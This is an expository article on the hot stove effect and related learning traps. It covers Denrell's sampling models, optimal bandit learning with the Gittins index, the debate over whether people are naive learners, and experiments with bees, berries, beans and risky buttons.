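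If both options are worth 0 and $b=0.5$, the learner in the model picks the risky option 34 percent of the time, but 50 percent of the time once she sees the forgone payoffs. A person who knows the true odds but dislikes variance enough to pick the risky option 34 percent of the time would stay at 34 percent, because she learns nothing new from the extra payoffs. Denrell found that the experiments available in 2007 agreed with the prediction that seeing forgone payoffs increases risk taking.

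The model predicts that information about forgone payoffs increases risk taking even when the risky option is the worse one. It raises the risky option's share of choices from 58 percent to about 69 percent if that option is worth +1, and from 16 percent to about 31 percent if it is worth -1. So more risk taking does not always mean better choices, and an experiment that only counted good choices could miss the effect.

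Both explanations can also be true of the same person. Suppose a learner dislikes risk and so treats the risky option as if it paid 0.5 less than she believes it does. Under selective feedback, she picks the risky option, worth 0, in 24 percent of rounds. When she can also see forgone payoffs, she picks it in about 40 percent. The hot stove effect accounts for this 16-point difference, and her dislike of risk accounts for the remaining 10 points short of an even split. Her dislike of risk also makes her belief more pessimistic under selective feedback, because she avoids the option for longer. Evidence that cautious people underestimate risky options therefore doesn't rule out an inborn dislike of risk.

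A finding that people's caution depends on their past does not show that pessimistic beliefs caused it. *Hot Stove Effect* notes that risk taking should decline with experience, since the chance of having had at least one bad result grows over time. But someone who dislikes variance may also become more cautious as she discovers how variable an option is. The evolutionary model in *Risk attitudes in a changing environment* predicts that inherited risk preferences should also depend on past events. In that model, good and bad conditions tend to persist, so the options available now help predict the future, and an animal benefits from adjusting its caution to them.

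A fixed preference has a harder time explaining why people would take more risks when they can see forgone payoffs, though regret could contribute. Someone who keeps seeing the wins she missed may start to gamble because missing them is unpleasant, even if her estimate of the risky option was already right. An experimenter could check for this by asking participants what they think the risky option pays on average. If the hot stove effect is responsible, their estimates should rise along with their risk taking.

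Denrell also showed that, outside this simple model, the preference for the sure option can arise even when the learner follows an optimal policy. He found that it can turn into risk seeking when the risky option's payoffs are negatively skewed, meaning that the option usually pays a little more than its average and occasionally far less.

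## When giving up is rational

The learners described so far kept a plain average of their payoffs or moved their beliefs part of the way toward each new payoff, and none of them planned ahead. A more sophisticated learner works out what each try might teach her and what that knowledge would be worth later. She does better than the others but is still subject to the hot stove effect, because even the best possible policy sometimes leads her to abandon a good option and never find out that it was good.

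### Incomplete learning

*A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) brought this problem into economics. It considers a seller who can choose among a few prices but doesn't know how well the product will sell at each. The seller learns only about the price he charges, so he faces a bandit problem. Rothschild found that even a seller who follows an optimal policy may never learn the demand for his product. He may switch away from the better price after a few slow days, and if the other price does about as well as he expected, he has no reason to go back. Two sellers in identical markets can therefore settle on different prices, though neither has reasoned incorrectly.

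In what economists call incomplete learning, a learner permanently gives up on an option that looks bad. Trying the option loses money on average, but it may teach her something that helps later. Once enough evidence has built up against the option, that knowledge is no longer worth the expected loss, so she stops. She then learns nothing new about the option, so she has no reason to try it again.

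De Lara (2017), in *Rationally Biased Learning*, gives a new proof of this for a choice between a sure payoff and a risky option with one good and one bad outcome. In his example, a traveler can take a short path through grass that may hide a snake, or a long, safe detour. She doesn't know how often the snake is there and can find out only by walking through the grass. Suppose she maximizes her expected discounted payoff and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. Once she takes the detour, she never goes back to the grass. A safe walk never makes her switch, so if she gives up the grass, she does so right after a bite.

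She stays away forever only because her circumstances don't change. If a flood made the detour longer, the grass might become worth the risk again, even though she had learned nothing new about the snake. Her habit of continuing after a safe walk is more robust. De Lara shows that it requires only that the detour be better than a bite and worse than a safe walk.

### An option that is either good or bad

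A small example shows how often an optimal learner goes wrong. A sure option pays 0, and a risky option is equally likely to be good or bad. If it is good, it pays +1 with probability 3/4 and -1 otherwise. If it is bad, these probabilities are reversed. The learner knows all this except whether her risky option is good or bad. Her discount factor is 1/2, so a payoff in the next round counts half as much as the same payoff now. She would choose the same way without discounting if the game had a 50 percent chance of ending after each round.

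A good option yields 1/2 per try on average and a bad one -1/2. Each win triples the odds that the option is good and each loss divides them by three, so the learner's belief depends only on the number of wins minus losses. The odds start even, so the first try yields 0 on average, the same as the sure option. Trying is still worthwhile, because she can continue after a win and stop after a loss. The plan of trying until losses outnumber wins is worth 0.131.

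Quitting after one net loss is optimal. The probability that the option is good has by then fallen to 1/4, so another try would lose 1/4 on average. It would also have a 3/8 chance of a win, which would return the learner to even odds, where her plan is worth 0.131. But that value would come a round later and so count for half, which means the chance of a win adds only 0.025. If she waited for a second net loss before quitting, the value of her plan would fall from 0.131 to 0.069.

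A bad option is certain to fall one net loss behind sooner or later. Let $x$ be the chance that a good one does. Either the first try is a loss, or it is a win and the option must then fall back by one twice:

$$x=\frac14+\frac34x^2$$

The solution is $x=1/3$. (The other root, 1, does not apply because a good option tends to move ahead.) Out of 1,200 learners, 600 have a bad option and all of them drop it. The other 600 have a good option, and 200 of them drop it, 150 after a single try. Each of the 800 quitters correctly judges from her evidence that her option had a 1/4 chance of being good, since exactly 200 of the 800 options were good.

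A more patient learner is less likely to abandon a good option. If she quits at $m$ net losses, the chance that she abandons it is $(1/3)^m$, because its record has to fall by one net loss $m$ times. De Lara suggests treating the discount factor as a measure of how long a person expects to go on choosing. For daily decisions, an average of one year corresponds to a factor of about 0.997, and fifty years to about 0.9999.

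| Discount factor | Net losses at which quitting is optimal | Good options abandoned | Quitter's probability that the option is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 in 3 | 1/4 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 1 in 9 | 1/10 |
| 0.997 | 5 | 1 in 243 | 1/244 |
| 0.9999 | 8 | 1 in 6,561 | 1/6,562 |

A learner who quits after enough losses will always abandon some good options. She could avoid this only by never quitting, but then she would keep every bad option too. If she quits at $m$ net losses, she loses exactly $m$ points on each bad option before dropping it. Raising $m$ by one means she abandons fewer good options but loses one more point on every bad one.

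Real people may quit sooner than this. De Lara notes that an optimal learner needs to keep only two running counts, of good and bad outcomes, but must also know whether to go on for every pair of counts. He puts the number of pairs at 133,225 for a year of daily choices. A simpler rule is to take the risky option only while its expected payoff is higher than the sure one, but this ignores the value of learning and so makes the learner more cautious. In the example, a learner who follows this rule and breaks ties in favor of trying abandons one good option in three at any discount factor, while the best policy at a discount factor of 0.9 abandons one in nine.

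### The Gittins index

A learner can plan among several unknown options by scoring each one separately, even though trying one postpones learning about the others. The mathematician John Gittins showed this in 1979. As *Risk-sensitive and risk-neutral multiarmed bandits* (2007) summarizes the result, each option has an index that depends on its own current state, and a learner maximizes her expected discounted income by always picking the option with the largest index.

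An option's index is the sure payoff per round at which the learner is indifferent between taking that payoff forever and trying the option with the right to switch to the sure payoff at any time. In the example with a discount factor of 1/2, the risky option starts with an index of 0.089, so the learner would turn down a sure payoff of, say, 0.05 to try it, even though its expected payoff is 0. The index rises to 0.311 after one win, when the expected payoff is 0.25, and falls to -0.177 after one loss, when the expected payoff is -0.25.

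The index is higher than the expected payoff each time because it includes the value of what the learner may discover. After one loss, however, that value is too small to raise the index above the certain payoff of 0. An option's index changes only when she tries it, so it stays at -0.177 and she never returns. If trying the option to learn more isn't worthwhile now, a learner who discounts the future has no reason to do it later. UCB1, by contrast, always comes back to such an option.

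The same structure also appears when payoffs are not coin-like. *Bandit problems with Lévy payoff processes* (2009) studies a choice between a sure option and a risky one that is either high or low, with payoffs that arrive continuously and may jump. Under suitable conditions, the only optimal strategy is again a cutoff strategy.

Denrell's 2007 paper found a preference for the sure option even under an optimal policy. De Lara questions how far the paper treats optimal learning. He finds no mathematical statement of what the learner maximizes over time, and he notes that the paper concentrates on particular strategies. His objection is to the argument, and the conclusion still holds in the good-or-bad example. Good and bad options are equally common in that example, so risky options are on average as good as the sure one. Someone who could tell the two types apart would take the risky option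 half the time. Optimal learners end up with it only a third of the time if their discount factor is 1/2, and 44 percent of the time if it is 0.9.

Risk aversion can also be mistaken for risk seeking. According to *A note on optimal experimentation under risk aversion*, a more risk-averse learner may be more willing to try a risky option, because what she learns from it reduces the risk she will face later.

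### Why most rational learners end up pessimistic

The 1,200 learners in the example began with a probability of 1/2 that their option was good. In the long run, 800 of them put the probability at 1/4, and the other 400 are close to certain that their option is good. Two-thirds of the learners have therefore become more pessimistic. The average probability is still 1/2 because these learners outnumber the others two to one but have each moved only half as far.

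Denrell proved both halves of this for the two-period model, with learners who update by Bayes' rule instead of taking a plain average. His Theorem 4 covers the average belief. It assumes that the true values of options vary and that learners know how they vary, so their prior (the probabilities they hold before seeing any evidence) has the right mean. The average belief after both periods then equals this mean, however the size of the second sample depends on the first. The proof uses the fact that a rational learner can't foresee which way new evidence will move her estimate. If she expected it to lower her estimate on average, she would lower the estimate at once. Each sample therefore leaves the average belief unchanged, whatever its size.

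Under Theorem 5, most learners end with beliefs below the prior mean if payoffs and true values are both normally distributed and a higher belief after the first period leads to a larger second sample. As with plain averages, a large second sample overturns more first impressions than a small one, so good first impressions are overturned more often than bad ones. The pessimists have less evidence, however, so their beliefs stay closer to the prior. Denrell notes that the result looks odd, because every learner knows that only half of all options are below average, yet most believe that theirs is.

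He simulated 10 million such learners with the sample sizes of the earlier example: two draws, then ten or one. The prior mean is 0, and the true values have a variance of 1. When each option's payoffs also have a variance of 1, 53.4 percent of learners end below 0. He reports 57.7 percent for a payoff variance of 5, but an exact calculation gives 55.9 percent for that variance and 57.7 percent for a standard deviation of 5. As the noise grows further, the share rises toward 58.5 percent, the figure for learners who take a plain average.

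Theorem 4 is compatible with the earlier proof that a plain average comes out too low whatever the option's true value, even though a Bayesian learner with a very broad prior relies almost entirely on the average she has observed and so might be expected to share its bias. Denrell argues that a broad prior makes the noise small compared with the differences between options. The bias in an average is large only when the option's true value is close to the cutoff, and if true values are spread very widely, hardly any option is that close.

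### Four comparisons

Whether the optimal learner is biased depends on what her belief is compared with. The following figures are long-run averages, given as expected payoffs per try, for the good-or-bad example with a discount factor of 1/2.

| Group | Average belief | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| All learners | 0 | 0 |
| Learners who quit | -1/4 | -1/4 |
| Learners with a good option | +1/4 | +1/2 |
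| Learners with a bad option | -1/4 | -1/2 |

The first row is Theorem 4. The second shows that quitters are well calibrated, meaning that their probabilities match how often they turn out to be right. Neither row is evidence of faulty reasoning by the learner.

The third row shows the hot stove effect. Among learners whose option is good, the average belief is too low and stays too low. De Lara defines bias in a similar way, as the difference between what the learner concludes and what she would conclude if she knew the true probabilities. He proves that an optimal learner who gives up an option better than the sure one always overestimates the chance of a bad outcome. In the example, quitters put that chance at 5/8, while a good option loses only 1/4 of the time. De Lara adds that such mistakes become rarer as bad outcomes become rarer.

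Learners with a bad option overestimate it, because they stop before discovering how bad it is. This does them no harm, since they have already dropped the option. Learners who underestimate a good option and give it up lose 1/2 per round on average.

A learner can also underestimate an option without any adaptive sampling. Denrell describes a learner whose prior has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and who sees one payoff, with the same variance, from an option truly worth 5. On average, she will estimate its value at 2.5. Her caution is rational because options worth 5 are extremely rare under her prior. A larger sample would bring her estimate closer to 5. An experimenter who finds that people underrate an excellent option after a few tries should therefore account for such caution before attributing the result to the hot stove effect.

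### The dispute over naivety

Most explanations that trace biased judgments to biased samples assume that people are naive, meaning that they don't notice how their samples arose and don't correct for it. The psychologist Klaus Fiedler defended this view in *Beware of samples! A cognitive-ecological sampling approach to judgment biases* (2000), arguing that people cannot understand and control for the constraints on their samples, so any bias in a sample carries over into the judgment. Juslin, Winman and Hansson similarly proposed in *The naïve intuitive statistician* (2007) that people describe their samples accurately but uncritically treat them as representative of the wider population. Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013) explain that this view helps reconcile evidence that people are good intuitive statisticians with evidence that their judgments are full of errors.

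Le Mens and Denrell replied in *Rational Learning and Information Sampling* (2011) that the assumption of naivety is unnecessary. They proved that systematic errors can arise even when people process their information perfectly and know how they came to have it. Their result depends on search being "interested", meaning that people have a stake in the outcomes they learn from. A diner's search is interested because she has to eat the meals she learns from. Search is "disinterested" when, for example, an inspector samples dishes only to grade them.

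Le Mens and Denrell also found that it can be rational to favor options whose payoffs are easier to see. In the good-or-bad example, suppose the learner sees the payoffs of one risky option whether or not she chooses it. If that option is good, she will eventually find out and choose it. If she sees a good option's payoffs only by choosing it, she ends up with it two times in three. She therefore favors the visible option in the long run, even though she had no initial preference and the two options are equally likely to be good.

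The two sides are partly answering different questions. Le Mens and Denrell proved that rational learners can show the hot stove effect, but not that real people are rational learners. Fiedler and Juslin's claim is about real people, and it could be true even if the effect doesn't require naivety.

A hot stove learner also has less to correct than the word "naive" suggests, because her decision to quit depends only on payoffs she has already seen and taken into account. After one loss, the right probability is 1/4 whether she planned to stop there or was interrupted after planning to take ten draws. She errs only if she treats a single loss as conclusive evidence of the option's value. She does need to correct for selection when someone else chooses what she sees using information she lacks. If a friend mentions only his wins, for example, his silence is also evidence, and she will be misled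 if she ignores it.

Some of the experimental evidence for naivety concerns this second case. *What You See Is All There Is* (2020) reports an experiment modeled on news sources that choose which information to pass on by how well it fits the audience's prior belief. A substantial fraction of participants considered only the information in front of them. In *Metacognitive myopia in a novel paradigm combining advice taking and implicit, directed forgetting*, Scholten, Fiedler and Hütter asked 159 people to estimate the cost of building a house from price quotations, some of them invalid. Instead of ignoring the invalid quotations, participants tried to process them and correct for them afterward. Both experiments support Fiedler's general view, but neither tests people who decide for themselves when to stop trying an option.

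### Telling naive and rational learners apart

In *The Theoretical Beauty and Fertility of Sampling Approaches*, Fiedler, Juslin and Denrell recommend recording the sample each person saw and comparing it with her judgment. A bias already visible in the sample must have arisen before she began to think about it. This comparison separates the effects of sampling from those of memory and reasoning, but it doesn't distinguish naive learners from rational ones, because both start from the same lopsided samples. To distinguish them, an experimenter has to work out what each kind of learner would conclude from the sample.

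In the good-or-bad example, a naive learner who takes a plain average believes that the option pays -1 per try if she quits after one try, -0.33 after three and -0.11 after nine. A rational learner believes it pays -0.25 in every case, because losses always outnumber gains by one when she quits. Experimenters could tell participants about the two types of option, let them decide when to stop, and then ask how much they think another try would pay on average.

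Evidence from a related task suggests that people do not simply average what they observe. Fiedler and colleagues describe an experiment by Prager and others in which participants judged how likable a person was from a random sample of traits. The judgments followed the samples closely, but they became more extreme as the samples grew, as they should if people give more weight to larger samples. Participants also gave more weight to more informative traits. But they did not choose their sample sizes, so the experiment shows only that people can allow for sample size when someone else sets it.

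Another test would be how much the learner will pay for information. The rational quitter knows that she may have dropped a good option, which would be worth 1 to her in total. She should pay up to 0.25 to learn its type for certain, and up to about 0.05 to see one more payoff without having to take it. A naive learner who has concluded that the option is worth -1 would see no reason to pay for either. If the expected length of the game rises from two rounds to ten, a rational learner waits for a second net loss before she quits, but someone who only compares her running average with 0 quits at the same point as before.

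While a rational learner avoids an option, her belief about it stays the same because she sees nothing new. But Juslin's final report on the research project *Man as a naïve intuitive statistician* (2007–2012) describes evidence that when people get no feedback, they store the outcome they expected as if it had happened. A person who avoids an option and keeps imagining bad results could then grow more confident that it is bad without trying it again, which neither the plain averager nor the rational learner would do.

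People may also be pessimistic before they sample any option. Guo, in *Why so gloomy?*, attributes people's low expectations in bandit tasks to a prior that is set too low. In simulations, this low prior increased long-term gains for learners who wrongly assumed that payoff rates kept changing and chose among options by a simplified rule instead of the optimal one. The low prior may therefore compensate for other flaws in how people learn. An experimenter can check for a low prior by asking participants what they expect from each option before they try any, since the hot stove effect lowers estimates only after a disappointing result.

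## Traps that come from generalizing too soon

Most of the examples so far began with bad luck. But a learner can also form a lasting false belief when each option gives the same outcome every time, just by drawing too broad a conclusion from one bad outcome.

Suppose an island has red and black berries, some shiny and some dull. Only the shiny red ones make people ill, and the rest are good to eat. A forager who falls ill after eating a shiny red berry may conclude that all red berries are harmful. She then eats only black berries, which never make her ill. She would learn that the color alone is harmless if she ate a dull red berry, but her rule keeps her from trying one.

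The psychologists Rich and Gureckis (2015) called this trap the attentional hot stove effect in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*. A plainer name is the one-feature trap.

### What a one-feature rule costs

Suppose the four kinds of berry are equally common. Eating a good berry has a payoff of 1, leaving a berry on the bush has a payoff of 0, and eating a shiny red one has a payoff of −1, −3 or −5. The table shows the forager's average payoff per berry she comes across.

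| Rule | Harm of 1 | Harm of 3 | Harm of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat everything | 0.5 | 0 | -0.5 |
| Avoid all red berries | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Avoid only shiny red berries | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

By avoiding all red berries, the forager gives up a third of what she could gain. She never suffers a loss that would reveal the mistake, so the rule looks perfect to her. If the harm is large, the rule also leaves her much better off than eating everything would, which gives her another reason to be satisfied with it.

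She could discover her mistake by eating red berries, shiny or not, until one turned out to be good. On average, she would eat one harmful berry first. If the harm is 3, she loses a net 2 points in this test. She then gains an extra 0.25 per berry by following the true rule, so she makes up the loss after eight more berries on average, or 16 if the harm is 5. The test is worthwhile if she will be foraging for long, but she doesn't know that any red berries are good.

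### How attention narrows

Rich and Gureckis trace the trap to selective attention. According to most major theories of categorization, people learn to attend to the features that best distinguish one category from another. This usually helps, because most features of most things don't matter.

Rich and Gureckis simulated the process with a version of ALCOVE, a standard model of category learning. The model judges a new item by its similarity to remembered items. The similarity of items $x$ and $y$ is

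$$\exp\!\left(-c\sum_i \alpha_i\,|x_i-y_i|\right)$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are 1 if the item has feature $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, $\alpha_i$ is the attention paid to that feature, and $c$ sets how quickly similarity falls as items differ. A shiny red berry and a dull red one differ only in shine. With $c=6$, as in the simulations, their similarity is 0.22 if the attention weight on shine is 0.25, and 0.74 if it is 0.05. The less the learner attends to shine, the more a bad shiny red berry counts against the dull red ones.

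In the simulations, items had four features, two of which determined the outcome. Items with both of these features gave a loss of 5, and all others gave a gain of 1. Learners that got feedback only on the items they approached kept avoiding some of the good ones. This bias did not develop if they got feedback on every item, or if their attention weights stayed fixed.

The trap also did not develop when learners got the same amount of feedback on randomly chosen items. It therefore comes from which items learners get feedback on, and a shortage of feedback alone is not enough to produce it. Selective attention is not harmful in general. When learners got feedback on every item, those with fixed attention did poorly because they generalized too much from the bad items.

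### The beekeeper experiments

Rich and Gureckis then tested 101 people online in a game about collecting honey. Cartoon bees differed in their legs, wings, body pattern and antennae, which made 16 varieties. Bees with one combination of two of these features were dangerous. Participants saw each variety four times and decided each time whether to harvest from its hive. A friendly bee earned them 2 cents, a dangerous one cost them 10 cents, and avoiding the hive paid nothing. One group had selective feedback, while the other had full feedback and so also found out about the bees they avoided.

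In a final test without feedback, people chose correctly 71.5 percent of the time after selective feedback and 81.5 percent after full feedback. Either carelessness or reliance on a one-feature rule could lower accuracy, so Rich and Gureckis measured how often each person's choices matched the one-feature rule that fitted them best. The average match was 83 percent after selective feedback and 74 percent after full feedback. Someone who followed the true rule perfectly would match any one-feature rule 75 percent of the time, because the two rules disagree on a quarter of the bees. The selective-feedback group therefore tended toward the simpler rule and was not just choosing more erratically.

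The two groups did not differ significantly in earnings, partly because a few people with full feedback harvested from nearly every hive and were stung often.

In *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) ran further experiments in which people again fell into the trap. *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2024) reports that about 20 percent of participants in the 2018 experiments learned the true rule and about 45 percent settled on a one-feature rule.

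Ostrowski and colleagues repeated the first of these experiments in 2023. *The limits of learning*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, records the result as a success. The two feedback groups differed in their use of a one-feature rule by 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 in the original. If scores are normally distributed, a random person with selective feedback follows a one-feature rule more closely than a random person with full feedback about 63 percent of the time, down from 66 percent in the original. The entry also lists a successful 2021 replication by de Leeuw and colleagues.

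### Attempts to prevent the trap

The 2015 paper had proposed two remedies. One was to give every item a unique feature, so that learners would treat items as individuals. The other was to hide a random feature on some trials, so that learners couldn't rely on just one feature. In simulations, these remedies did little good after 64 trials but helped after 320.

Neither remedy made the trap less common when the 2018 experiments tested them on people, according to *Overcoming Learning Traps Through Social Learning* (Hayes, Young and colleagues, 2025). Making payoffs partly random did not reduce it either, and some of these changes made it harder for people to learn anything about which features mattered.

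In *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps*, Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025) changed the order of the first 24 bees instead. The bees in their game had three features, and a dangerous bee meant a loss of 3 points. In berry terms, one group saw both kinds of black berries first, then shiny red ones, so that color alone seemed to predict harm. This group saw the dull red berries last. A second group saw a protective order, with all three good kinds before the first harmful one. A third group saw the bees in random order. The table shows how many people used each rule in a final test. Participants not counted in the table fitted neither rule.

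| Feedback | Early order | True rule | One-feature rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Random | 72% | 5% |
| Full | Misleading | 72% | 8% |
| Full | Protective | 84% | 4% |
| Selective | Random | 48% | 21% |
| Selective | Misleading | 40% | 43% |
| Selective | Protective | 54% | 29% |

With selective feedback, the misleading order doubled the share of people who used a one-feature rule, and the protective order did not reduce it. When Liu and colleagues repeated the selective-feedback conditions with more abstract pictures, the misleading order again made the trap more common. This time the protective order reduced the use of one-feature rules, but it did not lead more people to the true rule.

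Liu and colleagues also found that the misleading order narrowed people's attention when feedback was selective. But they inferred attention by fitting ALCOVE to each person's choices, which is weaker evidence that attention caused those choices than eye movements would be. An earlier paper, *Examining the Relationship Between Selective Attention and the Formation of Learning Traps* (Liu, Newell and colleagues, 2024), found that people who ended up with different rules were already choosing differently within the first 32 trials. A later warning would therefore reach many people after they had settled on a rule.

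Watson and colleagues had modest success in preventing the trap in *The role of attentional processes in the emergence and prevention of learning traps* (2024), according to Hayes and colleagues. Changing the payoffs had a much larger effect. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment by Li, Gureckis and Hayes in which people lost 1 point for approaching any of three kinds of bee and earned 3 for approaching the fourth, and far fewer of them fell into the trap. This is probably because a learner who goes by one feature approaches two kinds of bee, one of which always brings a loss, so she soon sees that her rule is wrong.

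### How it differs from the hot stove effect

The hot stove effect starts with an unlucky sample, whereas the one-feature trap starts with a wrong rule, even if every payoff the learner has seen is accurate. Lee, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning traps lead to change blindness in dynamic environments*, add that the learner can use only past payoffs in the hot stove case but can also use features in the one-feature trap.

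Generalizing too soon lets a single bad result rule out more options. A diner who has one bad dinner may give up one restaurant. A beekeeper who is stung by one of the 16 varieties of bee and blames its stripes gives up all eight striped varieties, though four of them are safe and she may never have tried any of those four. Participants in hiring experiments have formed stereotypes about groups in a similar way.

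Random trials also affect the two traps differently. If the disappointed diner had to eat at the restaurant on randomly chosen nights, his average would approach the restaurant's true average. If the forager had to eat random red berries while paying attention only to color, she would learn that half of them are harmful. With a harm of 3, red berries are worth -1 on average, so she would be right to keep avoiding them as long as she couldn't tell the good ones from the bad. Random trials help her only if they also make her look at shine again, as they did in the simulations, where attention adjusted after every error.

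People often give up a false rule when evidence contradicts it, but don't find the true one. Lee and colleagues had 214 people play the bee game and, after 64 trials, changed which bees were dangerous without telling them. Among those with selective feedback, 21 had a one-feature rule that made them avoid the bees affected by the change. None of the 21 noticed the change, and 19 used the same rule to the end. Of the people who had learned the true rule, 69 percent noticed the change.

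Other participants had settled on the opposite one-feature rule, so they kept approaching bees that had become dangerous. Two-thirds of them noticed the change, and most gave up their rule, but most failed to find the new one. In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues told participants to expect changes, but this did not help those in the trap. Slides from the Becker Friedman Institute (2025) note, in relation to the 2018 experiments, that information is often freely available, so a lack of it may not be the only reason people explore too little.

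The two effects can also occur together. To a forager who ignores shine, red berries seem risky, good on some days and bad on others. If the harm were only 0.5, red berries would be worth 0.25 on average, so she would benefit from eating them even without telling good from bad. A few bad ones at the start could still make her avoid them, which would be an ordinary hot stove effect.

### Children explore more

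Young children fall into the trap less often than adults. Liquin and Gopnik (2022), in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task*, used 16 wooden blocks with spots or stripes in black or white. Players started with four stars or stickers and chose whether to put each block on a machine. Three of the four kinds of block earned them one more, and the fourth took two away.

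The 42 adults tried 59 percent of the good blocks, while the 64 children, aged four to seven, tried 84 percent. A player who always followed a one-feature rule would try 67 percent. Asked afterward which blocks were good, 10 percent of the adults and 70 percent of the children gave answers that fitted the true rule, while 69 percent of the adults and 28 percent of the children gave answers that fitted a one-feature rule.

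The 70 percent figure is inflated, because Liquin and Gopnik left out another 31 children whose answers contradicted what they had seen. None of those 31 had given answers that fit the true rule, since such answers can't contradict anything a child has seen. Counting them lowers the children's share to about 47 percent, still far above the adults' 10 percent. The blocks the children had tried also stayed in view, sorted into good and bad, which served as a memory aid. When Liquin and Gopnik showed them blocks in a new color, only 25 percent applied the true rule, so some may have remembered individual blocks without learning a rule.

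The children's extra knowledge did not bring them more reward. They finished with 9.41 stickers on average, and the adults with 9.64 stars. A player would have finished with 16 by knowing the true rule from the start, 12 by using a one-feature rule from the start, and 8 by trying every block. Younger children explored more than older ones but earned less. With only 16 blocks, a player has few chances to earn back what they lose by exploring. The stakes may also have been lower for the children, because nobody told them whether they could keep the stickers, whereas the adults were playing for money.

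In a third study, Liquin and Gopnik used the same procedure and exclusion rules for both age groups, and children again explored and learned more than adults. Children expected an uncertain block to turn out badly, just as adults did, but were more willing to try it anyway. In a fourth study, adults who saw the kind of evidence that children usually gather learned like children, and children who saw adult-like evidence learned like adults. Liquin and Gopnik conclude that the age groups differ mainly in how willing they are to explore, and less in how they reason from evidence. Hayes and colleagues urge some caution about the fourth study, because participants also got explicit hints about the rule.

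### Watching someone else choose

A trapped learner may also escape by watching another person. If the forager sees a neighbor eat dull red berries day after day, she can infer that they are safe, even if she never asks how they affect him. The neighbor's rule may be wrong too. Suppose he avoids everything shiny, including the shiny black berries that she knows are good. Each of them eats a kind of berry that the other avoids, and both avoid the shiny red ones. If each assumes that the other would not keep eating harmful berries, both can work out that only the shiny red ones are harmful.

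Budiono and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 552 people. Participants first played the bee game alone, then continued while seeing a partner's choices but not the partner's payoffs. In the first experiment, the partners were other participants. Only seven trapped learners had a partner who knew the true rule, too few to show an effect, and one of them escaped. In the second experiment, the partner was a computer program. A third of the 25 trapped learners whose partner used the true rule went on to learn it, compared with none of the 19 who kept playing without seeing a partner's choices. When the partner used the opposite one-feature rule, fewer than one in ten learned the true rule.

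In the third experiment, participants also read a description of their partner's rule. This raised the share who escaped to 80 percent with a partner who used the true rule, and to just over 30 percent with one who used the opposite one-feature rule. But more than 15 percent of the learners with a one-feature partner adopted the partner's rule and so fell into a different trap, even though they had already seen that some of the bees they would avoid under that rule were safe.

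Hayes and colleagues had 324 people watch a virtual player make 32 choices before returning to the game themselves. Nearly 40 percent of trapped learners found the true rule after watching a player who used it, and about 30 percent did so after watching one who used the opposite one-feature rule. Almost all of those who watched a player use their own false rule kept that rule. People who already knew the true rule did not abandon it after watching a player who used a worse rule.

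The two sets of experiments had mostly similar results for partners who use the true rule, but different results for partners who use the opposite one-feature rule. Hayes and colleagues suggest that their participants could work out the other player's rule more easily because they saw his choices in an unbroken run. However, the penalty for a dangerous bee was also higher in Budiono and colleagues' game (5 points, compared with 3), so trying an avoided bee was riskier there.

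In *Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps*, Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2025) ran five experiments and again found that most trapped learners stayed trapped after watching a partner who used the true rule. To escape, a learner must work out the partner's rule, conclude that she has been passing up good options, and then risk trying one.

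## Experiments on risk, trust and impressions of groups

The bee game compared people who saw only the results of their own choices with people who saw every result. Psychologists have used the same comparison to look for the hot stove effect in the risks people take, the strangers they trust and the impressions they form of groups.

### A safe button and a risky one

The psychologist Ido Erev and his colleagues study risk with a task in which a participant repeatedly chooses between two unlabeled buttons. One button pays a fixed amount, and the other pays sometimes more and sometimes less than that. The participant isn't told the odds. In one version of the task she sees only the payoff of the button she pressed, while in another she also sees what the other button would have paid.

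In the experiments that Denrell reviewed in 2007, people took more risks when they could see the payoffs from both buttons, as the hot stove effect predicts. This comparison tests the effect most clearly when good and bad outcomes are about equally common. If the risky button has a small chance of a large loss, people who see every payoff may take more risks partly because they give rare losses too little weight.

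Experiments are harder to interpret when every participant gets selective feedback. Van Dijk's (2014) master's thesis, *Exploration versus exploitation tradeoff in the partial feedback paradigm in decision making*, reports a hot stove effect in choices that Erev, Ert and Roth had collected. But without a comparison group that sees both payoffs, a dislike of risk alone could explain the same choices.

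*Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems* (Biele, Erev and Ert, 2009) provides the clearest evidence against the effect. In a restless bandit problem, an option switches between better and worse states over time, even while nobody is choosing it. In two experiments, the typical participant did not learn to avoid risk. Participants were most likely to choose the risky option right after winning on it, less likely right after losing on it, and least likely right after a safe choice.

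Suppose someone picks the risky option 80 percent of the time after a win, 60 percent after a loss and 30 percent after a safe choice. If wins and losses are equally common, she picks it in half of all rounds. She reacts to losses, as the hot stove effect requires, but she still usually picks the risky option again after one. Her inertia delays both her leaving the risky option and her returning to it.

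Biele and colleagues treat their result as a contradiction of the hot stove effect, and it does contradict the claim that selective feedback always makes people cautious. But a changing option gives people a reason to come back that a stable one does not. If an option has a 90 percent chance of staying in its current state each round, and a loss shows that it is in the bad state, the chance that it is in the good state is 10 percent after one round, 34 percent after five and 45 percent after ten. An old loss is therefore weak evidence about the option's current state. Participants responded to how often the states changed, so some of their willingness to return may have been a sensible reaction to the task.

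### Learning which beans are good

In *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004) studied likes and dislikes with a computer game called BeanFest, in which players encounter beans that differ in shape and number of speckles. In the basic game, eating a good bean adds 10 units of energy and eating a bad one takes 10 away, while leaving a bean alone reveals nothing about it. Each bean has the same effect every time, so a good bean never takes energy away. Players make mistakes because many beans look alike and no simple rule about shape or speckles separates the good ones from the bad.

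In the first experiment, 88 students played a game in which they saw 36 beans three times each. As the game went on, they ate fewer bad beans but no more good ones. They then classified beans as good or bad without further feedback. Among the beans they had already seen, they got 77 percent of the bad ones right but only 61 percent of the good ones, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

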